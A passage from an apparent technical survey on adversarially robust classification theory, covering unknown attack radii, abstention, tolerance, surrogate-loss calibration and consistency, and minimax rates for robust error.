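1. For every part of the sample on which zero robust error is possible at some candidate radius, find the largest such radius and a classifier that achieves it.
2. Sort the parts by this radius.
3. Take the part in the middle and ask the oracle whether its classifier is robust at each of its points. If it is, the true radius is no larger than the radius for this part. Otherwise the true radius is larger. Repeat with the remaining half of the list.
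4. Among the parts whose radius is at least the true one, take the part with the most points and learn from it as in the realizable case.

A sample of m points has 2ᵐ subsets, so the search takes about m steps, with up to m queries per step. The number of training inputs is of order d·2ᵈ·log(1/δ)/ε².

If the attacks are balls with the same radius everywhere, the learner can find r with far fewer queries. It picks any input x and submits a classifier that predicts +1 up to a distance s from x and −1 beyond. An attack succeeds only if r is greater than s, so binary search can identify the true radius among 1,000 candidates in ten queries. The learner then has a problem with a known radius, for which Hanneke and Shaeiri need order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² training inputs. This method requires an oracle that accepts any classifier, as the one in Lechner and colleagues' model does.

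### Different radii on the left and on the right

Some families are made up of several ordered families, such as balls of every radius under each of four norms. In the realizable case, the learner can train one classifier for each norm and use the oracle to choose among the four classifiers.

If the attacker's reach varies more freely, even a perfect oracle may not be enough. Suppose the inputs are again at −3 and 3, and the attacker can move left inputs by up to a and right inputs by up to b. A threshold with zero robust error must lie between −3 + a and 3 − b, so one exists if a + b is less than 6. It must lie between 2 and 2.5 if a = 5 and b = 0.5, but between −2.5 and −2 if a = 0.5 and b = 5. The samples are identical in both cases, and any single threshold is wrong under attack on half of all inputs in at least one of them.

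With an oracle, the learner can test the threshold 0 on both inputs, then move the threshold right if the attack on −3 succeeds or left if the attack on 3 succeeds, halving the interval each time. If a + b is at most 5.9, the good thresholds span at least 0.1, and the learner finds one within six tests. But a + b can be arbitrarily close to 6, so no fixed number of queries is always enough. Lechner and colleagues conclude that, in this strict sense, the problem is not learnable even with a perfect oracle.

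Allowing the classifier to abstain solves the problem without any queries. Under Lechner and colleagues' definition, abstaining counts as an error on an unaltered input but not on an altered one. The learner finds one threshold, at 3, as if only inputs on the left could move, and another, just above −3, as if only inputs on the right could move. It predicts a label only where the two resulting classifiers agree, so it predicts −1 up to −3, predicts +1 from 3 upwards, and abstains in between. This has zero error whenever a + b < 6.

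The same method works for any k ordered families in the realizable case. It needs a sample about k² times as large, because the k classifiers may disagree on some unaltered inputs, and it abstains whenever they do.

For some classes, the learner does not need a family of candidates. It considers all classifiers in H that fit the unaltered sample and answers only where they all agree. In the realizable case, one of them has zero robust error and is therefore right wherever the attacker can move an input, so any answer they all share is also right. The only errors left are abstentions on unaltered inputs. These become rare if H has a finite disagreement coefficient θ, which means that the classifiers that each differ from the best one on at most a share s of inputs together disagree on at most a share θs. For thresholds, θ is at most 2 if the inputs have a density. Lechner and colleagues' bound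 on the sample size is of order θ²(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

The attacker can still force such a classifier to abstain. In the example, moving an input slightly to the right of −3 is enough. Abstaining may be acceptable if a person reviews the rejected inputs, but not for a vehicle that must decide at once whether to stop.

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) finds a similar advantage against an attacker with no distance limit. In its model, a tiny change to an image can move the image's internal representation in a neural network by any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. The attack has a substantial chance of success on at least one class against any classifier that must always answer. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier that abstains when the closest training point is too far away can resist the attack if the classes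 are well separated. The learner can use data to choose the cut-off distance.

### Knowing nothing about the attack

When the learner has only an oracle and no family of candidates, as in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, finite VC dimension is no longer enough, and the relevant quantity is the Littlestone dimension L. It is defined for a learner that predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. L is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best such learner to make if some classifier in H fits all the labels. For a class of n thresholds, L is about log₂ n, because the adversary can keep choosing a point that splits the remaining thresholds in half. For thresholds anywhere on the real line, L is infinite, although the VC dimension d is only 1.

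The simplest algorithm goes through the training inputs and uses the oracle to attack the current classifier at each one. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm passes the altered input, with its true label, to a learner of the kind just described, which updates the classifier. The algorithm stops after a complete pass without a successful attack. Every successful attack is a mistake by the learner, so at most L attacks can succeed. In the realizable case, the algorithm needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε training inputs and about L queries for each.

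With a more complicated algorithm, the number of training inputs depends on d and the dual VC dimension d*, but not on L. The dual VC dimension measures the richness of H with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. The number of queries, however, is proportional to L and exponential in d and d*. According to Montasser, bagging reduces the exponential factor to a polynomial in d and d*.

The factor L cannot be removed in general. To learn one of n thresholds, any learner needs on the order of log n queries, even if it knows the distribution of unaltered inputs exactly. For other classes, the proven lower bound is only of order log log L. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a related lower bound for a known radius, showing that the number of queries to a local oracle must grow in proportion to a restricted version of the Littlestone dimension.

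With a perfect oracle and no restriction on the attack, a class is learnable exactly when L is finite, so thresholds on the real line are not learnable. But if the problem is realizable and the learner knows that the attacks are balls of some radius, it can learn these thresholds without querying the oracle.

Real attack programs sometimes miss an attack that exists. With such a program, the same paper guarantees low error only against that program, so a stronger attack could still succeed. The learner keeps updating its classifier until one has withstood about log(L/δ)/ε of the program's attempts in a row. A classifier with an error above ε would last that long with probability at most δ/L, and the learner makes at most L updates, so the final classifier's error is probably at most ε. The learner needs on the order of L·log(L/δ)/ε training inputs and as many queries to the program.

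A learner that can keep updating after deployment has a broader guarantee. After each successful attack, the learner receives the altered input and the true label and corrects its classifier. In the realizable case, at most L attacks succeed, even if the attacker changes methods. This approach suits a spam filter on a central server better than a system whose first mistake could be fatal.

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studies a harsher version in which an adversary also chooses the original inputs and their labels. The learner receives the altered input, predicts a label, and then receives the original input and its label. If the attack is known, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is D, a variant of the Littlestone dimension. If the attack is one of N candidates, about (D + 1)·log₂ N mistakes suffice, where D is the dimension for the true attack. The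 method trains one learner for each candidate, predicts by majority vote, and drops every learner that makes a mistake. When none are left, it brings them all back. Each mistake by the majority removes at least half of the remaining learners, and the learner for the true attack makes at most D mistakes, which limits the number of restarts. Ashkezari leaves infinite families, such as all radii in an interval, as an open problem.

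### Tolerance for a slightly larger radius

A different relaxation changes the benchmark. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced it in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022). For a tolerance γ > 0, the learner's robust error at r must be at most

(lowest robust error in H at radius (1 + γ)r) + ε.

The argument for this is that people rarely have a reason to prefer a radius of exactly r to a slightly larger one. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) extends the definition to regions of any shape by adding all points within distance γ of the original region.

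*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simple learner for the case in which zero error is possible at the larger radius, (1 + γ)r. The learner finds a classifier in H with zero robust error on the sample at that radius. At each position, it then predicts the label that this classifier gives to most of the surrounding ball of radius γr. In the earlier example with isolated wrong positions, this smoothing removes every error because a single point has no volume.

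The general proof also compares volumes. If an attacker moves x by at most r, the small ball around the new position lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x. In p dimensions, it fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))ᵖ of the larger ball. The smoothed label is right if the original classifier is wrong on less than half that share. To detect any larger region of errors, it is enough to check a finite number of positions in each large ball, and robustness at finitely many positions generalizes from a sample much as ordinary accuracy does. The resulting number of training inputs is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

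(d(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

For 28-by-28-pixel images and γ = 0.1, the term p·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 1,900. The bagging results of 2026 remove this term without requiring tolerance, so tolerance no longer reduces the number of training inputs. Its remaining advantage is that the learner trains only one classifier. The learner must still smooth or otherwise change that classifier, because Ashtiani and colleagues prove that for some classes with d = 1, no learner restricted to H can succeed even with tolerance.

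Tolerance helps with an unknown radius only if the lowest possible error changes little across the candidate radii. In the uniform example, a tolerant guarantee that covers both r = 0.1 and r = 0.3 allows an error of 0.50, which a constant classifier already achieves.

### Which procedures can be computed

Most of these results count training inputs and queries, not computing time. Binary search needs about ten training runs to find the largest radius without errors among 1,024 candidates. Each run minimizes the robust error on the sample at one radius, and doing this exactly is often computationally hard. Support vector machines are an exception, since the hard-margin problem is a quadratic program that standard software solves efficiently. Adversarial training is a heuristic substitute for exact minimization that isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

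Bagging needs many such runs but can perform them in parallel. Hanneke and Shaeiri's exact vote uses all 2ᵐ subsamples, although they show that a random selection is enough. Montasser's version needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) runs. For flat boundaries d* equals d, but for other classes it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. Montasser also proves that for some classes, any learner that relies on such runs needs at least d* of them to succeed, however large the sample.

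The agnostic binary search over all parts of the sample is practical only for very small samples. Perfect attack oracles are also generally intractable, even for simple attacks, although flat boundaries and 1-nearest neighbour are exceptions.

In extreme cases, no program can learn a class robustly, even though a sample contains enough information to do so. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) constructs an example from a class of thresholds on the even numbers and an attack whose definition refers to proofs in formal logic. A program can learn this class when there is no attacker.

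## Why easy-to-minimise losses can miss the robust optimum

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a sample is NP-hard even without an attacker. The number of errors changes in jumps, so a small adjustment to the classifier usually leaves that number unchanged and doesn't show which adjustments would reduce it. Most learning methods therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for the number of errors. Minimising the common surrogates leads to the Bayes classifier in the limit when the goal is low clean error, but under attack it can lead to a classifier with a much higher robust error than necessary.

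### Why convex losses are safe for clean error

A method of this kind gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The error count is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. A surrogate loss instead uses φ(m), for some decreasing function φ. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. All of these losses are convex, meaning their curves never bend downwards, which makes them easier to minimise.

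At an input where the label is positive with probability η, a score s has an average loss of

ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s).

The slope of this average at s = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and η is above 1/2, the average is falling at zero, so by convexity its lowest values are at positive scores. With the hinge loss and η = 0.7, for example, the average is 1.4 at s = −1, 1 at s = 0 and 0.6 at s = 1. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent for clean error exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. Consistency means that the clean error converges to the Bayes error whenever a sequence of score functions brings the average loss to its minimum.

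### Linear classifiers under attack

Let f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1. The score is then the signed distance from x to the boundary, and an attacker can lower the margin m by up to r. An attack succeeds if m ≤ r, so the error count jumps at m = r instead of m = 0.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss handles this jump correctly for all distributions. They studied calibration, which requires that, at each input, any score whose average loss is close to the minimum also has a robust error close to the minimum. Consider an input with η = 1/2. A score beyond r in either direction has a robust error of 1/2. A score between −r and r has a robust error of 1, because the attacker can always produce the wrong label. A suitable loss must therefore give small scores a higher average loss than large ones.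 But if φ is convex, the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is convex and symmetric, so it is lowest at s = 0, where the robust error is 1.

Adversarial training has the same problem. For these classifiers, the worst-case loss within r is φ(m − r), which is still convex. Suppose every input is at (1, 0), 55% of labels are positive and r = 0.5. The learner can choose any score from −1 to 1 by rotating w. The worst-case logistic loss reaches its minimum of 0.966 at a score of about 0.27, but every attack succeeds there, so the robust error is 1. A score of 1 has a higher loss, 1.026, but a robust error of only 0.45.

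In a two-dimensional example, Bao and colleagues compared the best linear classifiers under a hinge loss and a non-convex ramp loss, both shifted to the right. With the hinge loss, 10.4% of inputs were within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 1.2% for the ramp loss. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extends the negative result to generalized linear models, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends it to neural networks and the class of all classifiers.

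Some non-convex losses are calibrated, such as the shifted sigmoid φ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(m − β)) for any β > 0. With β = 1, the sum φ(s) + φ(−s) is 1.46 at s = 0 and 1.38 at s = 1, so scores near zero give a higher total loss. The unshifted sigmoid is not calibrated because this sum is 1 at every score. Convex losses can also be calibrated if η always stays far enough from 1/2.

Calibration does not guarantee consistency, however, and Bao and colleagues withdrew their original claim that it does. A single linear classifier may be unable to give every input its best score. Suppose 60% of inputs are at (0.3, 0) with positive labels and 40% are at (0.9, 0) with negative labels. At r = 0.1, the best choice is w = (1, 0), with a robust error of 0.4. At r = 0.5, no boundary through the origin can classify the positive inputs robustly, and the best choice is w = (−1, 0), with a robust error of 0.6. The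 shifted sigmoid is calibrated at both radii but does not depend on r, so minimizing it gives the same classifier at both, and that classifier must be suboptimal for at least one.

### A convex failure without the linear restriction

Robust error cannot be minimized one input at a time, so it is not obvious that a best classifier exists, even when the learner can use any classifier. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) proved that a minimizer exists for balls in any norm. This minimizer is the r-optimal classifier of earlier sections. One step shows that very irregular classifiers are unnecessary. Suppose a classifier labels a point +1, but every ball of radius r that contains the point also contains a point labelled −1. An attacker can already cause an error on every positive input that could be moved to this point, so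 changing the point's label to −1 cannot increase the robust error.

Minimizing a convex surrogate need not lead to this classifier. In the uniform example, where inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the constant classifiers are optimal when r is above 0.207. The attacker's best strategy is to rank the positive inputs from left to right, rank the negative ones the same way, and move each pair of equal rank to its midpoint. Paired inputs are at most 0.414 apart, so an attacker who can move inputs by 0.207 can do this for every pair. Both labels are then equally likely at every moved input, so no classifier has a robust error below 1/2, and no score function has an average worst-case loss below φ(0) if φ is convex.

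A score of zero everywhere achieves φ(0), and so, in the limit, does any score function that shrinks to zero. Take r = 0.3, the logistic loss and f(x) = (x − 1/2)/c:

| c | Average worst-case logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.64 |
| Lowest possible | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The loss converges to its minimum, but the classifier is always the threshold at 1/2, and its robust error stays at 0.64. A constant score of 1 has the optimal robust error of 0.50, but its loss of 0.813 is higher than every loss in the table.

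*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a more extreme example. Both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and the attacker can move any input to any other. A score of 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else also drives a convex loss to its minimum as n grows, but the robust error is 1 for every n.

They proved that this kind of failure is the only obstacle. A continuous, decreasing loss that tends to zero is consistent for robust error under every distribution exactly when

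the lowest value of [φ(s) + φ(−s)]/2 is less than φ(0).

When both labels are equally likely, the average value of such a loss is lower at some nonzero score than at zero, so scores cannot stay near zero as the loss approaches its minimum. Every convex loss violates the condition. The shifted sigmoid and the other "shifted odd losses" that *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proposed satisfy it.

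The ρ-margin loss also satisfies it. This loss is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays there. The proof is short. The worst-case loss is never smaller than the robust error, because it is 1 whenever an attack succeeds. The two are equal for a classifier whose scores are all ρ or −ρ. They therefore have the same minimum, so the excess robust error of any score function is at most its excess loss. However, the loss is flat outside the range from 0 to ρ, so a badly misclassified input gives a gradient method no direction to move in.

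### When a convex loss is enough

A convex loss can still be consistent for robust error on a particular distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proved that if the inputs have a density, a convex loss that is consistent for clean error is also consistent for robust error exactly when the minimiser of robust error is unique "up to degeneracy".

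Ordinary uniqueness would be too strict, because relabelling a position that affects no attack gives a different classifier with the same robust error. Frank describes a classifier by its positive region. Two optimal regions A and B are equivalent if every region that contains their overlap and lies within their union is also optimal, so the positions where A and B disagree can be labelled in any way. The minimizer is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent.

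In the uniform example at r = 0.3, the whole line and the empty set are both optimal regions. The region given by the threshold at 1/2 lies between them but is not optimal, so the minimizer is not unique in this sense. When r is below 0.207, the minimizer is unique in this sense, and convex losses are consistent.

For every r, there is an optimal attack, which moves the inputs so that the two classes are as hard to tell apart as possible. The Bayes error of the resulting distribution equals the lowest possible robust error. The minimizer is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, under some optimal attack, the positions where both labels are equally likely have probability zero. At those positions, a convex loss allows scores close to zero of either sign.

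The table applies the theorem to the uniform example and to four that Frank worked out.

| Distribution on a line | Radii at which convex losses are inconsistent |
|---|---|
| Uniform inputs from 0 to 1, η(x) = x | 0.207 and above |
| Two bell curves, equal spread and probability | Half the distance between the means, and above |
| Two bell curves, equal mean and probability, different spread | None |
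| Densities (1 − x)/3 and (1 + x)/6 from −1 to 1 | Only 0.225 |
| Uniform inputs from −1 to 1, η = 1/4 below zero and 3/4 above | All |

In the first two cases the classes are equally common, so whenever a constant classifier is optimal, the opposite constant is too. In the fourth, two thirds of inputs are positive, so only one constant is ever optimal. The optimal classifier is then unique except at the radius where that constant ties with a threshold classifier.

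The last case is more worrying, because the Bayes classifier is unique and η is never close to 1/2. At r = 0.1, every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has the lowest possible robust error, 0.325, because moving the threshold right protects some negative inputs and exposes exactly as many positive ones. A convex loss reaches its minimum with scores of zero throughout this strip. If the scores there approach zero with mixed signs, the robust error can be 0.40. The theorem does not show that a training algorithm would produce such scores, but minimising the loss does not rule them out.

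One direction still holds without a density. If the best attack leaves no evenly balanced positions, every loss that is consistent for clean error is also consistent for robust error. This covers all distributions on which some classifier has zero robust error. In more than one dimension, there is no general method for checking uniqueness. Frank also leaves open whether a unique Bayes classifier and suitably regular densities guarantee uniqueness at small radii.

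### What a low surrogate loss guarantees

Consistency describes only what happens in the limit, as the expected worst-case loss approaches its minimum. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) bounds the excess robust error of a score function in terms of its excess worst-case loss. If zero robust error is possible, the robust error is at most the worst-case loss divided by φ(0), because every successful attack incurs a loss of at least φ(0). A worst-case logistic loss of 0.01 then guarantees a robust error below 0.015.

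With noisy labels, the bound depends on η*, the probability of a positive label after the attacker's best attack. If η* is always at least a away from 1/2, the excess robust error is at most

2.62 / (φ(0) − C(1/2 − a))

times the excess loss, where C(η) is the lowest average loss at an input with that η. Suppose we take the last distribution in the table and pull its two halves apart, leaving a gap of at least 2r. The attacker now gains nothing by moving inputs, so a = 1/4, and the factor for the logistic loss is about 20. The gap turns a distribution on which convex losses fail at every radius into one where the error falls in proportion to the loss. When η* can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 but the minimizer is unique, a weaker bound holds. For two bell curves with equal spread, it deteriorates as r approaches half the distance between the means. Whether any of these bounds is the best possible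 is an open question.

Even a consistent loss can rank two imperfect classifiers in the wrong order. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss always ranks classifiers by robust error only if it equals the error count times a positive constant, plus an amount that depends only on the true label. Their result covers attackers with a fixed distance limit and attackers with a limit on the average distance.

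Logistic loss can be lower for a classifier that is almost always wrong than for one that is always right. Suppose scores do not change within r of any input. One classifier is right everywhere with a margin of 0.001, so its robust error is zero and its logistic loss is 0.693. Another is right on 1% of inputs with a margin of 10 and wrong on the rest with a margin of −0.001. Its robust error is 0.99, but its logistic loss is only 0.687. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 also ranks the first classifier as worse, at 0.999 against 0.99, although this loss is consistent. Le and colleagues also found pairs of networks trained on the CIFAR-10 images in which the one with lower cross-entropy under attack made more errors. Choosing between models by their worst-case cross-entropy is therefore unreliable.

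### Smoothing the jump for linear classifiers

Dohmatob keeps the jump at r and smooths it by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. Let Q be a function that falls smoothly from 1 to 0, such as the upper tail probability of a Gaussian. For a bandwidth h > 0, the estimator is the w that minimizes

(1/n) Σ Q( (yᵢ w·xᵢ − r)/h ),

subject to a scaling of w under which an attack lowers the margin by exactly r. For Euclidean attacks, w has length 1. For attacks under the maximum norm, the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. As h goes to zero, the sum approaches the share of training points with a margin of r or less, which is the robust error on the sample.

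Smoothing noticeably changes the count only for margins close to r. The method therefore needs an assumption that margins do not pile up at any value. Dohmatob's "small-ball" assumption is that, for every permitted w and every number u,

P( |Y w·X − u| ≤ t ) ≤ g(t),

where g(t) goes to zero with t. If the margins have a density of at most b for every w, then g(t) = 2bt.

The regret, measured against the best linear classifier, is then with high probability at most of order

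g(h√log(1/h)) + Q(√log(1/h)) + √(d log n / n)

at all radii simultaneously. The first two terms come from smoothing and the third from sampling. The sampling term covers every r because "the margin under w is at most r" describes a half-space in the space of points yx, and a sample estimates the probabilities of all half-spaces at once. The smoothing terms cover every r because the small-ball assumption holds for every u. With a Gaussian Q and margins of bounded density, an h of order d log n / n makes the total of order √(d log n / n). Up to the logarithm, this is the best possible rate even without an attacker.

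In simulations with two Gaussian classes in 20 dimensions, the robust error approached the best possible value for attack radii between 0 and 1 as n grew from 100 to 10,000. Dohmatob also tested a sigmoid with a fixed bandwidth of h = 1, as a stand-in for the calibrated losses of Bao and colleagues. On two elongated Gaussian classes in the plane, the shrinking bandwidth reached the best robust error, but the fixed one did not.

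Each radius still has its own classifier. If the inputs near 0.3 and 0.9 in the earlier example were slightly spread out, the method would return opposite classifiers for r = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

The guarantee can also be weak because it compares only against linear classifiers. If the two classes form rings around the origin, every linear boundary through the origin misclassifies half of the inputs, although a circle might separate them perfectly. The comparison also excludes constant classifiers, whose predictions an attack cannot change. At a large enough attack radius, every classifier in the comparison has a robust error close to 1, so a classifier with small regret can still fail on almost every input under attack.

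The theorem applies to the exact minimizer of the smoothed sum. Because this sum is not convex, the available algorithms guarantee only a stationary point, where the slope is zero. Dohmatob reports that these points were global minima in all the experiments but has no proof that this happens in general. A smaller h reduces the smoothing error but makes the function rougher and harder to minimize.

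Dohmatob presents the estimator as a practical alternative to adversarial pruning, arguing that pruning is NP-hard. This is wrong for two classes, because the matching algorithm described earlier prunes efficiently. Pruning also converges to the best classifier of any shape, but its rate of convergence is unknown.

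## How fast robust error can fall, and why the boundary's shape matters

Zhang and colleagues work out the lowest robust error that any learner can guarantee with n training points and an attack radius of r. That error depends on how many inputs lie close to the classifier's boundary, and therefore on the boundary's shape.

### Clean errors and exposed inputs

Zhang and colleagues define the excess robust error of a classifier f as its robust error at r minus the Bayes error, and its excess clean error as its clean error minus the Bayes error. Unlike regret, excess robust error includes the damage that an attack does even to the best classifier at the same r. In the uniform example, where inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the threshold at 1/2 has zero regret at r = 0.1. Its robust error is 0.36 and the Bayes error is 0.25, so its excess robust error is 0.11.

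An input is exposed if f gives a different label to some point within distance r of it. The boundary susceptibility probability, B_r(f), is the probability that a random input is exposed. For every classifier, distribution and radius,

½ (excess clean error + B_r(f)) ≤ excess robust error ≤ excess clean error + B_r(f).

The proof handles each input x separately. Let Δ be the distance between η(x) and 1/2, so the lowest possible clean error at x is 1/2 − Δ.

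- If x is not exposed, an attack cannot change the prediction. The excess robust error at x then equals the excess clean error.
- If x is exposed, the attacker can produce either label, so the attack succeeds whatever the true label is. The robust error at x is 1 and the excess is 1/2 + Δ. The sum on the right-hand side is 1 if f agrees with the Bayes classifier at x, and 1 + 2Δ if it does not. Since Δ is at most 1/2, the excess lies between half of this sum and all of it.

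Averaging over the inputs gives the result. In the uniform example, the threshold at 1/2 has no excess clean error and exposes a share 2r of the inputs. Its excess robust error is r + r², slightly more than half that share. A constant classifier exposes no inputs, and its excess clean error and excess robust error are both 1/4.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) and *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) give the exact formula for robust error mentioned earlier, which adds to the clean error only the exposed inputs that f labels correctly. Counting all exposed inputs instead can overestimate robust error by up to a factor of two, but that count depends only on where the inputs lie and where the classifier's boundary runs, not on the labels.

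### Short and long boundaries

Bungert and colleagues interpret the additional term as a kind of perimeter. If inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, the exposed ones form a strip of width 2r along the boundary, so their share is about 2r times the boundary's length. At r = 0.02, a classifier that predicts +1 inside a disc of radius 0.2 and −1 elsewhere exposes 5% of the inputs. Sixteen separate discs of radius 0.05 have the same total area but four times the circumference, so they expose 20%.

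A flat boundary exposes few inputs to attack. If the inputs have a standard Gaussian distribution, at most a fraction 0.8r of them lie within distance r of the boundary, in any number of dimensions. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, consider a broader family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Their algorithm produces a classifier whose clean error is within order ε of the best linear classifier's and which exposes at most a fraction of order r + ε of the inputs. They also note that a boundary defined by a high-degree polynomial can expose a large fraction of inputs even when r is small.

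### Smoothness and margin

A nonparametric learner does not fix the boundary's shape in advance, so a guarantee needs some other limit on how long the boundary can be. Zhang and colleagues get this limit from two properties of η. If η is the height of a landscape and sea level is 1/2, the positive label is more likely on land, the negative label is more likely under water, and the Bayes classifier's boundary is the shoreline.

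The smoothness β limits how abruptly the height can change. For β up to 1, the condition is

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖^β

for some constant L. With L = 1, β = 1 lets η change by at most 0.01 over a distance of 0.01, while β = 1/2 allows a change of 0.1. For β above 1, the slope of η must also vary gradually.

The margin exponent α limits how much of the landscape lies near sea level:

P( |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0.

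A large α means that few inputs have nearly even odds. In the uniform example this probability is 2t for t up to 1/2, so α = 1.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) explained in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* that α and β cannot both be large if the inputs fill the space fairly evenly. A smooth η changes slowly near the boundary, where it equals 1/2, so many inputs have nearly even odds. If the slope of η is at most L, then η is within t of 1/2 at every point within t/L of the boundary. The share of inputs with η this close to 1/2 is therefore at least of order t, which rules out any α above 1. In general, η can cross 1/2 only if α times the smaller of β and 1 is at most 1. If η never crosses 1/2, a constant classifier achieves the Bayes error and no attack can harm it.

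### The minimax rate

The minimax rate is the lowest excess robust error that a learner can guarantee for every distribution with a given α and β, up to a constant factor. If η is equally smooth in all d directions, the rate is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + attack term.

The attack term has three regimes:

| Smoothness and margin | Attack term |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r log(e/r) |
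| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | r |

The first part of the rate, the statistical term, is the rate Audibert and Tsybakov found for clean error. Suppose the learner estimates η by averaging labels over a distance h. Variation in η over that distance causes an error of order h^β, and noise in the labels causes one of order 1/√(nhᵈ). The two errors are of the same order when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and each is then of order δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)). The classifier mainly goes wrong where η is within order δ of 1/2. Such inputs have probability of order δ^α, and a wrong prediction there adds order δ to the clean error, so the total is of order δ^(1+α), which is the statistical term.

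The attack term does not depend on n, so no amount of data reduces it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. In the first regime the exponent of r is below 1, which makes small attacks disproportionately harmful. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, for example, the term is r^(3/4), or about 0.0056 at r = 0.001. In the last regime, which includes the uniform example, the term is proportional to r, as it is for a single smooth boundary.

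The rate is a poor guide to regret because, when the attack term dominates, most of the excess may be damage that no classifier could avoid. The learner may then be much closer to the best robust classifier than one would infer from the rate.

### Why no classifier can avoid the attack term

Suppose the inputs lie on a line and their labels, which have no noise, alternate in stripes of width w. A classifier that follows the stripes leaves every input within r of a label change open to attack, while one that ignores a stripe misclassifies every input in it, which adds error proportional to w. If the stripes are narrow enough, following them leaves every input open to attack, as in the earlier sine-wave example.

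If η is smooth, narrow stripes are cheap to ignore. Since η equals 1/2 at the edge of each stripe, it cannot get far from 1/2 inside a narrow one. In the construction that Zhang and colleagues use for the lower bound, η differs from 1/2 by order h^β in stripes of width about h. If a classifier ignores the alternation between two neighbouring stripes, it makes the less likely prediction on a share h of inputs, and each such prediction adds order h^β to the clean error. The total cost is of order h^(β+1). If the classifier follows the alternation, it exposes a share of at least r/4. Every classifier must pay one of these costs, so each pair of stripes costs at least of order

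min( h^(β+1), r ).

The two losses are equal when h = r^(1/(β+1)). In the first regime, stripes of this width do the most damage, because ignoring narrower stripes adds less error and the margin condition allows fewer of the wider ones.

Suppose there are M pairs. They cover a share of order Mh, and η is within order h^β of 1/2 throughout. The margin condition limits this share to order h^(αβ), so M can be at most of order h^(αβ−1). If each pair adds r to the error, the total is r·h^(αβ−1), which equals r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) at the most damaging width h. With β = 1, α = 1/2 and r equal to one millionth, that width is 0.001 and M is about 32, so the attack adds about 32 times as much error as it would with a single change of label.

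When αβ = 1, a distribution can have only one pair of stripes of any given width. But if β is above 1, it can have a pair at one width, another at half that width, another at a quarter, and so on down to r^(1/(β+1)). The number of pairs grows like log(1/r), and each adds error of order r, which explains the logarithm in the second regime. If β is 1 or less, so many changes of label would violate the margin condition. When αβ is above 1, a single change of label is enough to add error of order r.

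These are worst cases, and the worst distribution is different for each r. If inputs on a line have a bounded density and the more likely label changes only finitely many times, the Bayes classifier's excess robust error is at most proportional to r. Such a distribution can still look like one of the bad cases when r is comparable to the width of the stripes.

### Why robustness needs a wider bandwidth

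To show that the rate is achievable, Zhang and colleagues divide the space into cells of side h and fit a polynomial to the labels in each cell. The classifier predicts +1 wherever the polynomial is at least 1/2. When h is small, the polynomials follow η closely, but the classifier's boundary can be long.

Consider β ≤ 1 and a sample large enough for label noise to be negligible. The boundary then passes only through cells where η is within order h^β of 1/2. These cells have a total probability of order h^(αβ), so there are about h^(αβ−d) of them. In each cell the boundary has an area of at most order hᵈ⁻¹ and exposes a share of at most order r·hᵈ⁻¹. The total exposure is of order r·h^(αβ−1), and the excess clean error is of order h^(β(1+α)). For β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, ignoring constants, these costs are:

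| Bandwidth h | Excess clean error | Exposed inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
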